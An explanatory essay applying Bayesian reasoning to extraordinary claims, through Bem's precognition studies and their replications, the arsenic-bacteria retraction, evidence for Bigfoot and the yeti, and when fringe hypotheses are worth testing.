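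McMahon's example of Caesar's last breath is different because the claim, that you have inhaled a molecule of it, is surprising but not improbable given what chemists know. If each breath contains one of those molecules on average, and the molecules are scattered at random, a person who takes fifteen breaths in a minute has only about one chance in three million of inhaling none in that time. Someone who works this out learns that her first guess did not fit what she already had reason to believe, which is different from overcoming a low prior probability with new evidence.

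Extraordinary evidence is evidence that would be very improbable if the claim were false and much more probable if it were true. The exact pattern of cracks in the hiker's plaster cast is very improbable whether an ape or a bear made the print, so it favours neither explanation. Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1*, a blog post on the maxim, similarly defines extraordinary evidence by whether it favours a hypothesis strongly enough to offset its low prior probability. Such evidence need not be strange, expensive or large in quantity, so a line of newsprint can qualify. The testimony of a thousand sincere witnesses may not qualify if the same trick could have fooled them all.

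### Bem's experiments on precognition

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments, with more than a thousand participants, that seemed to show people responding to events that had not yet happened. In the first, a hundred Cornell students each saw two curtains on a computer screen and tried, 36 times, to click on the one that hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each click, so a student could do better than chance only by somehow anticipating the choice. The students chose correctly 53.1 per cent of the time when the picture was erotic and 49.8 per cent of the time when it was not.

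If the students were only guessing, about one in a hundred such experiments would produce a score of 53.1 per cent or higher. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results, and Bem calculated that chance alone would produce a combined result this strong about once in 75 billion attempts.

These figures describe only what would happen by chance, so they are not likelihood ratios. In the first experiment, the students made 828 correct choices in 1,560 erotic trials, 48 more than expected from guessing. Even if we assume that people choose correctly 53.1 per cent of the time, the rate that best fits this result, the result is only about 19 times more probable than it would be under guessing. A reader who initially gave the claim a one in a million chance of being true should have raised that to about one in 50,000.

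Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues made a similar argument with a much lower prior in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* (2011). They gave precognition an illustrative probability of 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, and showed that a flawless experiment with a likelihood ratio of 19 would raise it only to 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹. They doubted precognition partly because casinos make money. A gambler who could foresee red or black as well as Bem's students foresaw erotic pictures could start with 100 euros, bet 10 at a time and have a 48.6 per cent chance of reaching a million before going broke.

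They also reanalysed Bem's data without that prior. For each of ten tests they calculated a Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio averaged over the sizes an effect might have if it exists. Only one test gave "substantial" evidence for precognition, conventionally a factor between 3 and 10. Three gave substantial evidence against it, and the evidence from the other six was too weak to matter either way.

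In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem and the statisticians Utts and Johnson (2011) objected to the averaging. They pointed out that, if precognition exists, Wagenmakers's calculation gave a 57 per cent probability to effects of 0.8 or more on a standard scale. Effects in psychology are usually between 0.2 and 0.3, and nobody expected anything so large from precognition. If a hypothesis gives much of its probability to large effects, finding a small one provides little support for it. With a more realistic range of sizes, they calculated a combined Bayes factor of 13,669 in favour of precognition.

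They were right that the assumed effects were too large. On their figure, a reader who started at one in a million would give precognition about one chance in 74. But both calculations compare precognition with pure chance and leave out the possibility that the experiments shared a flaw. If there was at least one chance in a hundred that something about the way Bem ran and analysed his experiments would produce such results without precognition, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 100.

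Bem's methods gave reason to suspect such a flaw. Wagenmakers and colleagues noted that the first experiment had tested several kinds of picture and that only the erotic ones showed an effect. If the frightening pictures had shown one instead, Bem might have offered a different explanation. He also looked for differences between men and women without a clear reason to expect any. A researcher who tries several analyses has several chances to find an effect. Bem and colleagues replied that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set. Such replications guard against chance results, but much less against habits of analysis that one laboratory brings to all its experiments.

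Bem had recognised the general problem himself. He explained in his original paper (quoted by Bem and colleagues) that he had avoided complicated statistics because a reader with a low prior might reasonably suspect that "some unknown flaw or artifact is hiding in the weeds".

Possible hidden flaws are a problem for the sceptics' figure too. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculated that about 2,000 participants performing like those in the first experiment would give a Bayes factor of around 10²⁴, enough to overcome even a prior of 10⁻²⁰, provided the experiment was carefully run and every choice was made in advance. But nobody can reduce the chance of fraud or a software fault to near 10⁻²⁰, so no single experiment, however large, could persuade a person who held that prior. Bem and colleagues had reason to complain that a sceptic can set a prior low enough to rule out any data anyone could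 reasonably offer. A prior of one in a million also expresses strong doubt, but good experiments could overcome it.

### Attempts to repeat Bem's results

Other psychologists soon tried to repeat the experiments. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, repeated the ninth, which had produced the largest effect. Participants saw 48 words and typed as many as they could remember. The computer then picked 24 at random for them to practise. Bem had found that people remembered more of the words they would later practise. Three British laboratories tested 50 people each, using Bem's software, and found no such effect. In Bem's experiment, the person who corrected participants' spelling could see which words were for practice. This could have biased the results, so Ritchie and colleagues used people who could not see which words were for practice.

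In *Correcting the past*, Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues ran seven more memory experiments, with 3,289 participants, and also found no evidence of an effect. When they combined all the attempts to replicate Bem's two memory experiments, the average effect was 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero.

Bem suggested that sceptical experimenters might unconsciously prevent their participants from showing psychic ability, according to Live Science's *Controversial Psychic Ability Claim Doesn't Hold up in New Experiments*. This could be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to support as well as to refute. If precognition is expected to appear only when believers run the experiment, a sceptic's failure to find it no longer counts against it. To support the hypothesis, somebody must then show that believers and sceptics get different results.

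Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, asked 15 supporters of Bem's interpretation, including Bem, and 14 opponents to agree on a design for replicating his first experiment. The software sent each result straight to a public archive that kept a permanent record of every change, and outside auditors checked the project. These precautions made fraud and selective analysis much less likely, so the results could provide stronger evidence.

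Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, who chose correctly in 49.89 per cent of 37,836 trials with erotic images. This result was 72 times more probable if people were guessing than if they could do better than chance. A reader who had given the effect even odds should have lowered its probability to about one in 73. Kekecs and colleagues found no sign that participants did better with experimenters who believed in the paranormal. They concluded that Bem's original result was probably an artefact and that this type of experiment was unlikely to reveal psychic powers if they exist, but they did not claim to have disproved such powers in general.

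An earlier pooled analysis of 14 experiments like Bem's first, with 863 participants, had found a positive effect. Pooling can reduce the role of luck, but a bias shared by many of the experiments remains in the average. Wagenmakers and colleagues were wary of pooled results for this reason. They quote the critic George Price, who said in 1955 that no mass of experiments would impress him as much as "just one good experiment".

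A later project shows how easily chance can produce an apparent discovery, even under strict rules. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three large online versions of the same experiment, with 26,483 participants. The first found no precognition, but its participants scored slightly below chance, at 49.48 per cent. The researchers then predicted that a second study would also differ from chance, and it did, at 49.65 per cent over 127,000 trials. Guessing would produce a difference at least that large about once in 77 such studies. The effect disappeared in the third study, where participants scored 50.07 per cent over 217,800 trials.

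Walleczek and colleagues thought a statistical fluke or some other problem with the method was a more plausible explanation than a psychic effect that came and went. Odds of one in 77, which would be good evidence for an ordinary claim, are weak evidence for one that starts at a million to one against.

### The arsenic bacteria

In December 2010 the journal Science published a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues about a bacterium from Mono Lake in California. They reported that it could grow using arsenic in place of phosphorus and that it built arsenic into its DNA. Phosphorus forms part of the backbone of DNA in every known organism, and chemists knew that the corresponding arsenic bonds break down quickly in water. This made the claim very improbable, though it challenged science much less than precognition does.

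The researchers had grown the bacteria in a liquid with plenty of arsenic and no added phosphorus, and had detected arsenic in the DNA they extracted. Critics pointed out that the ingredients contained traces of phosphate, perhaps enough to sustain a microbe that needs little phosphorus. Arsenic from the liquid could also have stuck to the DNA, which had not been washed thoroughly. The growth and the detected arsenic were both fairly probable even if the bacterium used phosphorus as other organisms do, so their likelihood ratios were modest. Growing more bacteria in the same liquid would have added little evidence, because the same impurity would have been present.

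Two 2012 papers in Science addressed these alternatives. The microbiologist Rosemary Redfield, an early critic, and her colleagues purified the DNA more carefully and detected no arsenic bound into it. A team in Zurich found that the bacterium tolerated arsenic but still needed phosphate to grow. The original growth experiments were enough evidence for that tolerance, which biologists already knew in other microbes.

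Science retracted the 2010 paper in July 2025, over its authors' objections. The editors had concluded that the experiments did not support the paper's main claim, but they did not allege fraud.

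## When finding nothing is evidence against Bigfoot and the yeti

Nobody has produced a body, a skull or even a tooth that zoologists accept as coming from Bigfoot or the yeti, an ape-like creature from Himalayan folklore. The hiker's friend thinks this counts against the hiker's ape. The hiker replies, as many believers do, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Whether he is right depends on how likely people were to have found something by now if the ape existed.

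### The argument from ignorance

An argument from ignorance infers that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Textbooks often list it as a fallacy. In one notorious example, Senator Joseph McCarthy treated people as suspected Communists because he had found "nothing in the files to disprove" it.

Pigliucci and Boudry compare McCarthy with a biologist who discovers a species and assumes that it inherits its traits through DNA, because nothing suggests otherwise. The biologist's argument has the same form as McCarthy's, but hardly anyone would object to it, because the biologist already has good reason for the assumption. Every organism that biologists have studied uses DNA, so a new one very probably does too. McCarthy had no comparable reason to think that a given citizen was a Communist. A government file also wouldn't normally contain proof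 that somebody was not a Communist, so the lack of such proof was almost no evidence that they were one.

Arguments that something does not exist can be good or bad in the same way. The traditional theory of acupuncture holds that an energy called qi flows through the body along paths called meridians. If a sceptic objects that scientists have found no such energy, a believer may accuse her of arguing from ignorance. Pigliucci and Boudry side with the sceptic, because an energy that affects people's health should have measurable effects, and medical researchers would probably have noticed them.

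They also describe how such a dispute should proceed. The sceptic first argues that if the thing existed, we would expect to have certain evidence of it. If she is right, the believer has to produce that evidence or give an independent reason why it would be missing. The hiker might say that scavengers and acidic soil soon destroy any carcass in the forest. This is an independent reason, since his friend can check it by asking how often people find dead bears. Saying that the apes bury their dead would not be an independent reason, because his only grounds for believing it are that nobody has found a body.

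### How much an empty search counts

Suppose that, if the ape exists, each season of fieldwork has a 10 per cent chance of producing a body or clear DNA. An empty season then has a probability of 90 per cent if the ape exists and 100 per cent if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so by Bayes' rule a single empty season lowers the odds that the ape exists by only 10 per cent.

If each season's chance of finding the ape is independent of the others, fifty empty seasons multiply the odds that it exists by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, a 194-fold cut. A person who began at even odds should now put the chance that the ape exists at about one in 195. The friend, who began at one in ten thousand, should now put it at about one in two million.

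In general, if each search has a chance *d* of success when the animal exists, *n* empty searches multiply the odds by

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

The result is very sensitive to *d*.

| Chance of success per season if the ape exists | Ten empty seasons divide the odds by | Fifty empty seasons divide the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 per cent | 1.7 | 13 |
| 10 per cent | 2.9 | 194 |
| 20 per cent | 9.3 | about 70,000 |

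The hiker's saying is nearly true even after half a century if the chance per season is 1 per cent, but it is badly wrong if the chance is 20 per cent.

These figures assume that the seasons are independent, but they may not be, perhaps because the ape lives in a valley that nobody visits or can smell people from a mile away. Suppose that, if the ape exists, there is a 10 per cent chance that this sort of fieldwork could never find it. Fifty empty seasons would then divide the odds by only about 9.6, and no number of seasons could divide them by more than ten. Someone who wants to learn much more has to search differently or elsewhere.

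In this example, nearly all the probability left after the fifty seasons belongs to an ape that fieldwork cannot find. So people who still believe after many failures naturally describe an increasingly elusive animal. But they should have thought that version unlikely from the start, because it requires an ape that exists and is also unusually good at hiding. Carl Sagan made fun of the extreme case by imagining a dragon in his garage that turns out to be invisible, to float above the floor and to breathe fire without heat, until nothing distinguishes it from no dragon.

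We can estimate a search's chance of success from zoologists' measurements for other large forest animals. In *Spatial patterns of reproduction suggest marginal habitat limits continued range expansion*, a study of black bears where forest meets desert around the Sierra Nevada, automatic cameras ran for a total of 63,636 nights and detected bears 510 times, or about once every 125 camera-nights. At a site with cubs, the cameras had an estimated 23 per cent chance of detecting one in a given month. If the months were independent, the cameras would miss the cubs for a full year only about 4 per cent of the time.

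If an ape living among these bears had been a hundred times harder to photograph than they were, the cameras would still have photographed it about five times on average. Cameras set up for bears, deer or mountain lions therefore also serve as a search for Bigfoot. But they cover only the places where they are installed, so one study around the Sierra Nevada is only weak evidence about forests elsewhere in North America.

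### Russell's teapot and missing fossils

Some searches would fail even if the thing they looked for existed. In 1952 the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for even the best telescopes to detect. He wrote that nobody could disprove it, but that it would be nonsense to say people therefore had no right to doubt it. An astronomer who looks for this teapot will see nothing whether or not it is there, so seeing nothing has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Disbelief in the teapot therefore has to rest on how improbable it was before she looked.

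The philosopher Alvin Plantinga objected that we do have evidence against the teapot. As far as anyone knows, a teapot could be in such an orbit only if a country had launched it. No country capable of that is likely to waste money on it, and the news would have reported the launch. Most of this objection explains why the teapot's prior probability is so low. The point about the news is also a good argument from missing evidence, because reporters would very probably have noticed a launch, even though astronomers could never see the teapot.

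Sceptics have a stronger case against Bigfoot than their occasional comparison to Russell's teapot suggests. A population of large animals has to eat, breed and die, and it leaves hair, dung and bones where people can find them. Sceptics can therefore appeal both to a low prior probability and to failed searches that had a real chance of success.

Creationists make the opposite mistake when they cite gaps in the fossil record as evidence against evolution. Pigliucci and Boudry answer that bodies fossilise only under rare conditions, so geologists should expect many intermediate species to be missing from the record even if evolution is true. Geologists have independent evidence that fossilisation is rare. For the gaps to count against evolution, a creationist would have to show that intermediate fossils are much more likely to turn up than geologists think.

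The hiker can fairly use this argument to explain why nobody has found a fossil of his ape. It explains the lack of fresh remains less well, because the apes are supposed to be alive now, in forests where hunters shoot bears and drivers hit them.

### Thirty hairs

Much of the physical evidence that believers offer is hair. In May 2012 the University of Oxford and the Museum of Zoology in Lausanne asked museums and private collectors for hairs that people had attributed to unknown primates. Sykes, Mullis and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *Genetic analysis of hair samples attributed to yeti, bigfoot and other anomalous primates*.

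The researchers received 57 samples, one of which was plant material and another glass fibre. From the rest they chose 37 that had a good record of where they came from or were of historical interest. They cleaned the surface of each hair to remove contamination, ground up the hair, and extracted a short stretch of mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit from their mothers. They then looked for the same sequence in GenBank, a public database. Seven hairs yielded no DNA, and the other thirty all matched known animals.

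| Supposed source | Hairs identified | What matched |
|---|---|---|
| Bigfoot (United States) | 18 | Five black bears, four wolves, coyotes or dogs, three cows, a horse, a sheep, a raccoon, a porcupine, a deer and a human |
| Almasty (Russia) | 8 | Three horses, two brown bears, an American black bear, a cow and a raccoon |
| Yeti (Himalayas) | 3 | Two bears, first reported as polar bears, and a serow, which is a goat-like animal |
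| Orang pendek (Sumatra) | 1 | A Malayan tapir |

The human hair, from Texas, needed a further test because modern humans and Neanderthals have the same sequence in the stretch of DNA that Sykes and colleagues used, and some enthusiasts think these creatures might be surviving Neanderthals. A more variable stretch showed that the hair came from a modern human, probably with European ancestry on the mother's side. Only one hair in thirty appeared human, which also suggests that the cleaning worked. If handling had contaminated the hairs, as it may have done with the hiker's tuft, many more would have looked human.

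For practical purposes, these results refute the claims about the thirty hairs. One supposed Bigfoot hair, for example, came from a cow. But identifying some hairs does not rule out that others came from an unknown primate. Sykes and colleagues wrote that their survey "cannot refute the existence of anomalous primates" and repeated the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

But the survey is still some evidence against Bigfoot. Its strength depends on what share of such hairs would be genuine if the animal existed. If the share were one in ten, the chance that all 18 supposed Bigfoot hairs would come from something else is 0.9¹⁸, or 15 per cent, so the result divides the odds that Bigfoot exists by almost seven. If only one in a hundred were genuine, the result divides them by just 1.2. The lower share may be closer to the truth, because enthusiasts pick up a lot of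 hair from fences and tree trunks. *The truth is out there*, a comment on the project written before the results came out, also raised the concern that hoaxers might send in samples.

A believer can therefore weaken this survey's evidence against Bigfoot by saying that most supposed Bigfoot hairs are misidentified. But unidentified hairs then lose most of their value as evidence for the animal. If only one in a hundred is genuine, an untested tuft very probably came from a bear, a dog or a cow.

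### The supposed polar bears

The strangest result in the survey involved two of the yeti hairs. One came from an animal that a hunter had shot about forty years earlier in Ladakh, in northern India, and the other from a bamboo forest in Bhutan. Sykes and colleagues reported that both matched a polar bear fossil more than 40,000 years old and did not match modern polar bears. They suggested that an unknown species of bear, or a hybrid of polar and brown bears, might live in the Himalayas and have contributed to the yeti legend. They called the result preliminary, since the matching stretch was only 104 bases long. (Bases are the chemical letters of DNA.)

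Other zoologists soon doubted it. Gutiérrez and Pine (2015), in *No need to replace an “anomalous” primate (Primates) with an “anomalous” bear*, compared the same stretch of DNA in 49 brown bears and 32 polar bears. The two species differed at only four positions, and none of these differences held for every bear. At one position, the yeti hairs had a base found in 40 of the brown bears and one of the polar bears. At another, they had a base found in nine of the brown bears and all of the polar bears. Because this stretch could not be used to tell the species apart, and brown bears were already known to live in the Himalayas, Gutiérrez and Pine saw no reason to think the hairs came from anything else.

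They also reported a correction by two other researchers, Edwards and Barnett, who had found that the sequences matched a recent polar bear from Little Diomede Island in Alaska, not the ancient one. Edwards and Barnett suspected that damage to the old DNA had produced the misleading sequence, though Sykes's group thought this unlikely.

Better DNA evidence settled the question of the hair from Ladakh. Lan, Gill and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary history of enigmatic bears in the Tibetan Plateau–Himalaya region*, studied 24 samples of hair, bone, skin, tissue and dung. Fifteen were bear samples used for comparison, from a national park, two zoos and a museum. The other nine, which included supposed yeti remains, came from a film company and a museum named after the mountaineer Reinhold Messner. Eight of the nine were from bears, and the ninth, a tooth from a stuffed exhibit, was from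 a dog.

One of the samples was a hair from Ladakh, probably from the same animal as Sykes's. Lan and colleagues assembled its complete mitochondrial genome, which has more than 16,000 bases, rather than reading only 104. The hair clearly came from a Himalayan brown bear. They also found that these critically endangered bears separated from all other brown bears roughly 650,000 years ago. The hunter's impression that his animal behaved unlike an ordinary brown bear is harder to assess, because nobody has published much about when or how he formed it.

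Lan and colleagues said their work strongly suggested that local brown and black bears were the biological basis of the yeti legend. This is a reasonable guess, but the DNA alone does not establish it. The samples show what some people had collected and labelled as yeti, but not what a villager saw on a ridge a century ago or whether a story began with any animal at all. Like Sykes's survey, the results remove several pieces of evidence for an unknown ape and make its existence somewhat less probable, because each relic was a chance to find something new.

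### Sightings and black bears

Most evidence for Bigfoot consists of sightings, which leave nothing to test in a laboratory. Researchers can still ask whether a known animal could explain the pattern of sightings.

In 2009 the biologist Jeffrey Lozier and his colleagues mapped reports of Sasquatch, another name for Bigfoot, in the western United States and Canada. They used an ecological niche model, a program that finds the conditions shared by places where people have recorded a species and predicts where else it could live. The predicted range of Sasquatch closely resembled that of the black bear. This realistic map is poor evidence that Sasquatch exists, because the model will draw a plausible range from any list of forest locations, and would do so even if every witness had seen a bear.

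The data scientist Floe Foxon extended the comparison to all of the United States and Canada in *If it's there, could it be a bear?*, later published in the Journal of Zoology. Foxon compared sightings in each state or province with the number of black bears there, adjusting for human population and forest area. There was about one sighting for every 5,000 bears. Sightings rose by an average of 4 per cent for every extra 1,000 bears (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 7 per cent). At that rate, a state with 10,000 more bears than another would have about 48 per cent more sightings, though the interval implies a range from 10 per cent more to nearly twice as many.

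The adjustments matter because places with more people have more witnesses, and places with more forest have more of whatever lives in forests. Florida has many sightings but relatively few bears. According to ScienceAlert's *For some reason bigfoot sightings keep showing up around bear hangouts*, Foxon attributes this to the many people in Florida who could mistake a bear for Bigfoot. An early version of the study used bear numbers from 2001 and sightings from other years. After a reviewer, Julie Sheldon, objected, Foxon used 2006 for both and replaced total land area with forest area.

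The correlation is weaker evidence against Bigfoot than it first appears. Sheldon suggested that Sasquatch might like the same habitat as bears. If an unknown ape ate berries and salmon in the same forests, its numbers might rise and fall with theirs, and sightings would track the bear population even if every witness was right. Adjusting for forest only partly solves this problem, because some forests may suit both animals better than others. State totals also can't show what any one witness saw. In Science News' *Seen Bigfoot or the Loch Ness Monster?*, Foxon said that nobody can settle whether Bigfoot is real without a specimen, but that a person who thinks he has seen one has probably seen a bear.

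The reported heights are a reason not to attribute every sighting to bears. According to ScienceAlert, witnesses usually describe an animal between 1.8 and 2.7 metres tall, while a black bear on its hind legs stands between about 1.2 and 2 metres, so the ranges barely overlap. Frightened people may well overestimate the height of a dark shape among trees. Some of them probably saw a person or a stump, in which case bears are not the whole explanation.

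The locations of Bigfoot sightings are another problem for believers. Jessica Landau, who studies American ideas about large animals at the University of Chicago, points out in Michigan Public's *A slew of new Bigfoot sightings, on-screen and off-Broadway* (2026) that most sightings are in state parks, which tend to be small and not very wild. Many witnesses went there to look for Bigfoot. People who expect to see Bigfoot are more likely to mistake a bear for it, so their reports are weaker evidence than those of hikers who weren't looking for it.

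If these sightings are genuine, the apes must often come close to paths, car parks and other visitors. A body, a clear photograph or a traffic accident should then be much more likely, so the lack of them is stronger evidence against the animal. A believer can reply that the apes live deep in the wilderness and that the park sightings are mistakes. That makes the empty searches less damaging, but it means discarding most of the sightings. He cannot use the sightings to show that the animal is widespread and then explain the missing bodies by saying that it hardly ever comes near people.

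### The Patterson–Gimlin film

The most famous evidence for Bigfoot is a 59-second film that Roger Patterson, a rodeo cowboy, shot in Northern California on 20 October 1967 with his friend Bob Gimlin. It shows a large, hairy figure walking away and turning briefly towards the camera. According to IBTimes UK's *Bigfoot's Biggest Scam?*, the anatomist Jeff Meldrum argued that details of the figure's body supported the film's authenticity, and the former Hollywood make-up artist Bill Munns questioned whether anyone in 1967 could have made such a convincing costume.

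The 2026 documentary *Capturing Bigfoot* makes a strong case that Patterson's 1967 Bigfoot film was a hoax. Its director, Marq Evans, obtained a reel that had spent decades in the safe of a man who once worked in Boeing's film department. The Los Angeles Times' *Was Bigfoot a hoax?* (2026) reports that the reel contains footage Patterson shot in 1966 of a different-looking Bigfoot, apparently as a rehearsal. Patterson died in 1972, but his widow, Patricia, and his son, Clint, say on camera that the 1967 film was staged. Clint also remembers finding second-hand fur coats in his father's locked shed. Bob Heironimus, who knew Patterson, has long claimed to be the man in the costume.

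Each item has an innocent explanation. The Bigfoot investigator Matt Moneymaker replies in *Statement by Matt Moneymaker* that people have always known Patterson was making a Bigfoot documentary when he got his footage. A documentary maker might well film an actor in costume to illustrate somebody's story, and might keep fur coats for the purpose. The reel would then be fairly likely to exist whether or not the later film was genuine. IBTimes UK cautions that the new material is not independently verified forensic proof.

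The family's statements are harder to explain. Clint was at home when his father returned and said he had caught Bigfoot on film, so he cannot testify to what happened at the creek. But he and his mother knew Patterson well, and neither had an obvious reason to make up a story about a hoax. Clint says his mother disowned him for a time when he told her he wanted to speak out. Their testimony, the 1966 reel and Heironimus's claim all fit a hoax well, and a believer has to explain each separately. According to Michigan Public, some believers instead give one explanation, that Evans's documentary is itself a fiction made with AI.

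If Patterson's 1967 film was a hoax, that would not show that Bigfoot doesn't exist. A believer who had multiplied his odds that the animal exists by twenty because of the film should divide them by about twenty, which returns them to what they would have been without it. He should also trust other films a little less. Supporters of this one argued for decades that nobody could have faked it, and if they were wrong, experts are worse at spotting a good costume than those supporters supposed.

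### Large animals that scientists found late

The hiker's best argument is that zoologists have missed big animals before. In 1992 biologists surveying a Vietnamese forest near the Laos border noticed long, almost straight horns in local hunters' homes. They belonged to the saola, a relative of cattle that weighs about as much as a grown man. No scientist had described it before, and it received its scientific name in 1993. In 1994 zoologists described a large deer, the giant muntjac, from the same mountains, and in 2017 they named a new great ape, the Tapanuli orangutan of Sumatra.

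The saola also shows how little cameras may reveal. Since 1992, automatic cameras have photographed it in the wild only a handful of times, and conservationists who search for it usually fail to find it. Someone who argued in 2010 that the saola did not exist, because a few years of camera-trapping had failed to find one, would have been wrong. The mistake would have been to assume that the cameras had a good chance of success.

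These cases should raise anyone's estimate of how long a large mammal can escape scientists in a remote forest, but they do less to support Bigfoot. Local people had saola horns on their walls, so biologists found physical evidence almost as soon as they visited the right villages. Scientists had missed the animal because war and politics had kept most of them out of those mountains. But biologists, loggers and hunters have worked in the Pacific Northwest for generations, and thousands of enthusiasts have searched specifically for Bigfoot. The Tapanuli orangutan is also a poor parallel, because scientists already knew that orangutans lived in that forest. They discovered that these orangutans were a different species from the others on the island.

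The hiker's argument works better for the yeti. The Himalayas are remote and thinly populated, as *The truth is out there* observes, while the United States had some 327 million mobile phones in 2013 and still produced only poor photographs of Bigfoot. Asia also has living apes and once had a giant one, Gigantopithecus, so an unknown ape there would fit better with what zoologists know. The yeti therefore has a higher prior probability than Bigfoot, and each unsuccessful search lowers its probability less. These advantages don't make the yeti likely to exist, and the relics tested so far came from ordinary animals.

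Evidence can come quickly when a large animal turns up somewhere unexpected. In recent years people began reporting black bears in the Oklahoma Panhandle, outside the species' historical range. Researchers followed up by putting cameras at 160 sites across western Oklahoma over two summers. They recorded bears at 20 of the sites and collected DNA to study where the animals had come from (Kleeberg, Lonsinger and colleagues, 2025, *Landscape associations and population genetics of a generalist carnivore*). These reports needed less support than Bigfoot sightings do, because a bear is a far more probable explanation of a sighting than an unknown ape, yet two summers of work produced more evidence for the bears than Bigfoot has had since 1967.

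## Why scientists need not refute every fringe hypothesis

The search for bears in western Oklahoma took two summers. Nobody could fund that much work for every report of an unlikely animal, a ghost or an engine that runs without fuel. The hiker's friend therefore thinks zoologists are justified in ignoring most such reports, but the hiker suspects that they are avoiding work that might prove them wrong.

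### The argument from limited resources

Her argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Testing a claim costs time and money.
2. People can think of far more claims than anyone could test.
3. Most fringe hypotheses, meaning those that nearly all relevant experts decline to take seriously, have low prior probabilities.
4. Scientists may therefore leave most fringe hypotheses untested, and they do not thereby concede that these hypotheses might well be true.

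The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce stated the first two premises in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), available on FromThePage. He said that hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood" and that verifying any one of them is so expensive that we must choose which to test on grounds of economy.

The first premise is true, but some tests take very little time or money. Peirce thought that scientists should try a hypothesis they can test in two or three days before one that would take a month, even if the quicker one seems a good deal less likely. The blogger cbuck similarly argues in *Mars Needs Eyeballs* that extraordinary hypotheses are worth testing when the experiments are extraordinarily cheap. A scientist who could settle a question in five minutes can't reasonably refuse because of the time it would take, unless a thousand people each want five minutes.

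The second premise is easy to confirm. A ufologist who chooses among ten options for each of ten details, such as where the aliens come from and how they travel, can state ten billion different hypotheses. Hardly anybody defends most of these, so scientists could limit themselves to popular claims, and they have tested some, for example by analyzing supposed Bigfoot hairs. But a failed test counts only against the version tested, and believers can always propose another, such as an ape that avoids cameras. Scientists save more effort when they know something that counts against many claims at once. A physicist who trusts the conservation of energy, for example, does not have to take apart each new perpetual-motion machine.

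The third premise needs the most care. Experts can dismiss hypotheses for bad reasons, and some theories they dismissed proved to be right. Peirce called it "a very grave mistake" to give much weight to how likely a hypothesis seems before testing, except in extreme cases, because such judgments are mostly subjective. Still, the premise is only about most fringe hypotheses, and a simple argument supports it. If people offer twenty incompatible explanations of the same light in the sky, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so they average at most 5 per cent. Aircraft, planets and satellites account for most of the total, which leaves little for the rest. This argument does not show that any particular fringe hypothesis is improbable, which requires comparing that hypothesis with background knowledge.

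Scientists can decline to test a fringe hypothesis without conceding anything, because declining to run a test is not evidence either way. If a zoologist gives Bigfoot one chance in ten thousand of existing before she turns down a hiker's proposal to look for it, she should give it the same chance afterwards. The same reasoning applies to more plausible ideas. If she thinks an idea has one chance in five of being true but lacks the resources to test it, she should keep that estimate and not start calling the idea unlikely because nobody has confirmed it.

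### When a test is worth running

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. Duerr and Fischer's *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) develops this distinction and points out that a scientist can reasonably pursue an idea she does not believe. It compares her choice to a health service's decision about which treatments to fund. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (2025) lists three things to weigh before pursuing an experiment: how much scientists could learn, how likely they are to learn it, and how much effort it would take. Nyrup's *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* develops an idea of Peirce's into a family of formal models.

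A simple version is enough here. Let *p* now stand for the prior probability of the claim, *V* for the value of discovering that it is true, *d* for the chance that the test would reveal this if it is true, and *C* for the cost of the test. The test is worth running when

*p* × *V* × *d* > *C*.

The hiker's friend can use this rule to explain why she won't spend her summer looking for the ape. She thinks there is one chance in ten thousand that it exists, and one in ten that a season of fieldwork would find it if it did. If the discovery would be worth $100 million, the expected benefit of the summer is $1,000. Cameras, travel and wages might cost $30,000, so the search fails the rule. It would pass only if the discovery were worth more than $3 billion. The hiker may still want to search, since he was going to spend the summer in the forest anyway and searching would cost him almost nothing.

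A search for something even less likely can be worth doing if the discovery would be important enough. In July 2025 astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third interstellar object seen in the solar system. It looked mostly like a comet, but a probe from another civilisation could also arrive this way. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2025) reports a five-hour session checking the object for artificial radio signals on 18 December, the day before its closest approach to Earth.

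They do not give a cost, so suppose that the session and analysis cost $20,000. Suppose that the object had one chance in 100,000 of being a probe, and that a probe had one chance in ten of transmitting something the telescope could detect. If proof of alien technology is worth $100 billion, the expected benefit was $100,000, five times the cost. The $100 billion is a guess, but governments spend heavily on related questions. *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb, 2025) puts the planned cost of the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that will look for signs of microbes on 25 planets, at more than $10 billion. If proof were worth only $100 million, as for the ape, the expected benefit would have been $100 and the session would have failed the rule.

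The astronomers alternated between pointing the telescope at the object and away from it, because a signal that appears in both directions probably comes from Earth. They recorded 471,198 possible signals. A computer compared the two directions and ruled out all but nine, which the astronomers inspected and attributed to human interference. They concluded that, at the frequencies they covered, the object carried no transmitter broadcasting steadily in all directions with a power above 0.1 watts, about a tenth of a mobile phone's.

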